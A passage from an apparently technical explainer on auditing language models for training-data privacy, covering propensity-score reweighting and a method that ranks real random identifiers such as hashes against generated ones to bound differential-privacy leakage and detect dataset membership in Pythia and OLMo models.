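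On Pythia-12b, a much larger model, the correction removed most of the attack's apparent success on arXiv papers, GitHub code and PubMed articles. It changed little for Wikipedia and two other web sources, where the two groups differed less.

These results describe an attack's average success over a population and give no lower bound on ε. Errors in the propensity scores can also bias the estimate in either direction, whereas Zero-Run stays valid if the errors always understate the overlap. Reweighting is useful for comparing attacks or estimating typical memorisation, but rejecting a privacy claim requires such a bound.

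### Identifiers that anyone can generate

A third approach avoids propensity estimation by auditing only records whose distribution is known exactly. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses random identifiers such as cryptographic hashes, shortened links and cryptocurrency addresses. Before anyone looks at the model, a freshly generated string is as likely as the real one to have been in the training data, so π(x) is known without a classifier.

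For each real identifier, the auditor generates c − 1 alternatives and ranks all c by how familiar they seem to the model. Under ε-DP for replacing one record with another, the real identifier comes first with probability at most

e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε).

With c = 2 this is the usual cap. Each correct answer is stronger evidence when there are more candidates to choose from, as in the audits of Mahloujifar and colleagues with several candidate canaries. Rossi and colleagues had 197 identifiers for their DP experiments. If δ is zero, guessing all 197 correctly could certify an ε of at most 4.2 with two candidates per identifier, and at most 7.6 with 32. In their tests on Pythia models fine-tuned with DP-SGD, more candidates helped at large ε. Fewer candidates worked better at small ε, because picking one string out of 32 is hard when the model leaks little.

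These models were trained only on the identifiers, so the experiment tests the method rather than any model in use. On the original Pythia-12b, Rossi and colleagues measured how well an attack based on the model's loss separates real identifiers from generated ones. For identifiers in the training data, the AUC was 0.718 on GitHub code but only 0.503 on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For identifiers outside the training data, the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.52, as expected if the generated strings match the real ones.

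They also pooled several attacks over 100 identifiers to test whether a whole dataset had been in the training data. With a threshold of 0.01, the test was correct for every dataset they tried on three Pythia models and on OLMo, another open model. It even detected the Stack Exchange data, on which the loss attack on single identifiers barely beat guessing.

The generated strings must have exactly the same distribution as the real identifiers. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated strings with the wrong mix of capital and small letters, the test gave false positives. Differences in date or writing style can cause the same error in other audits. The method also measures leakage only for the identifiers. A hash has no meaning and usually does not resemble other training text, so a model may memorise it more or less readily than a sentence about a person. A bound obtained from hashes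 therefore cannot show how exposed that person is.
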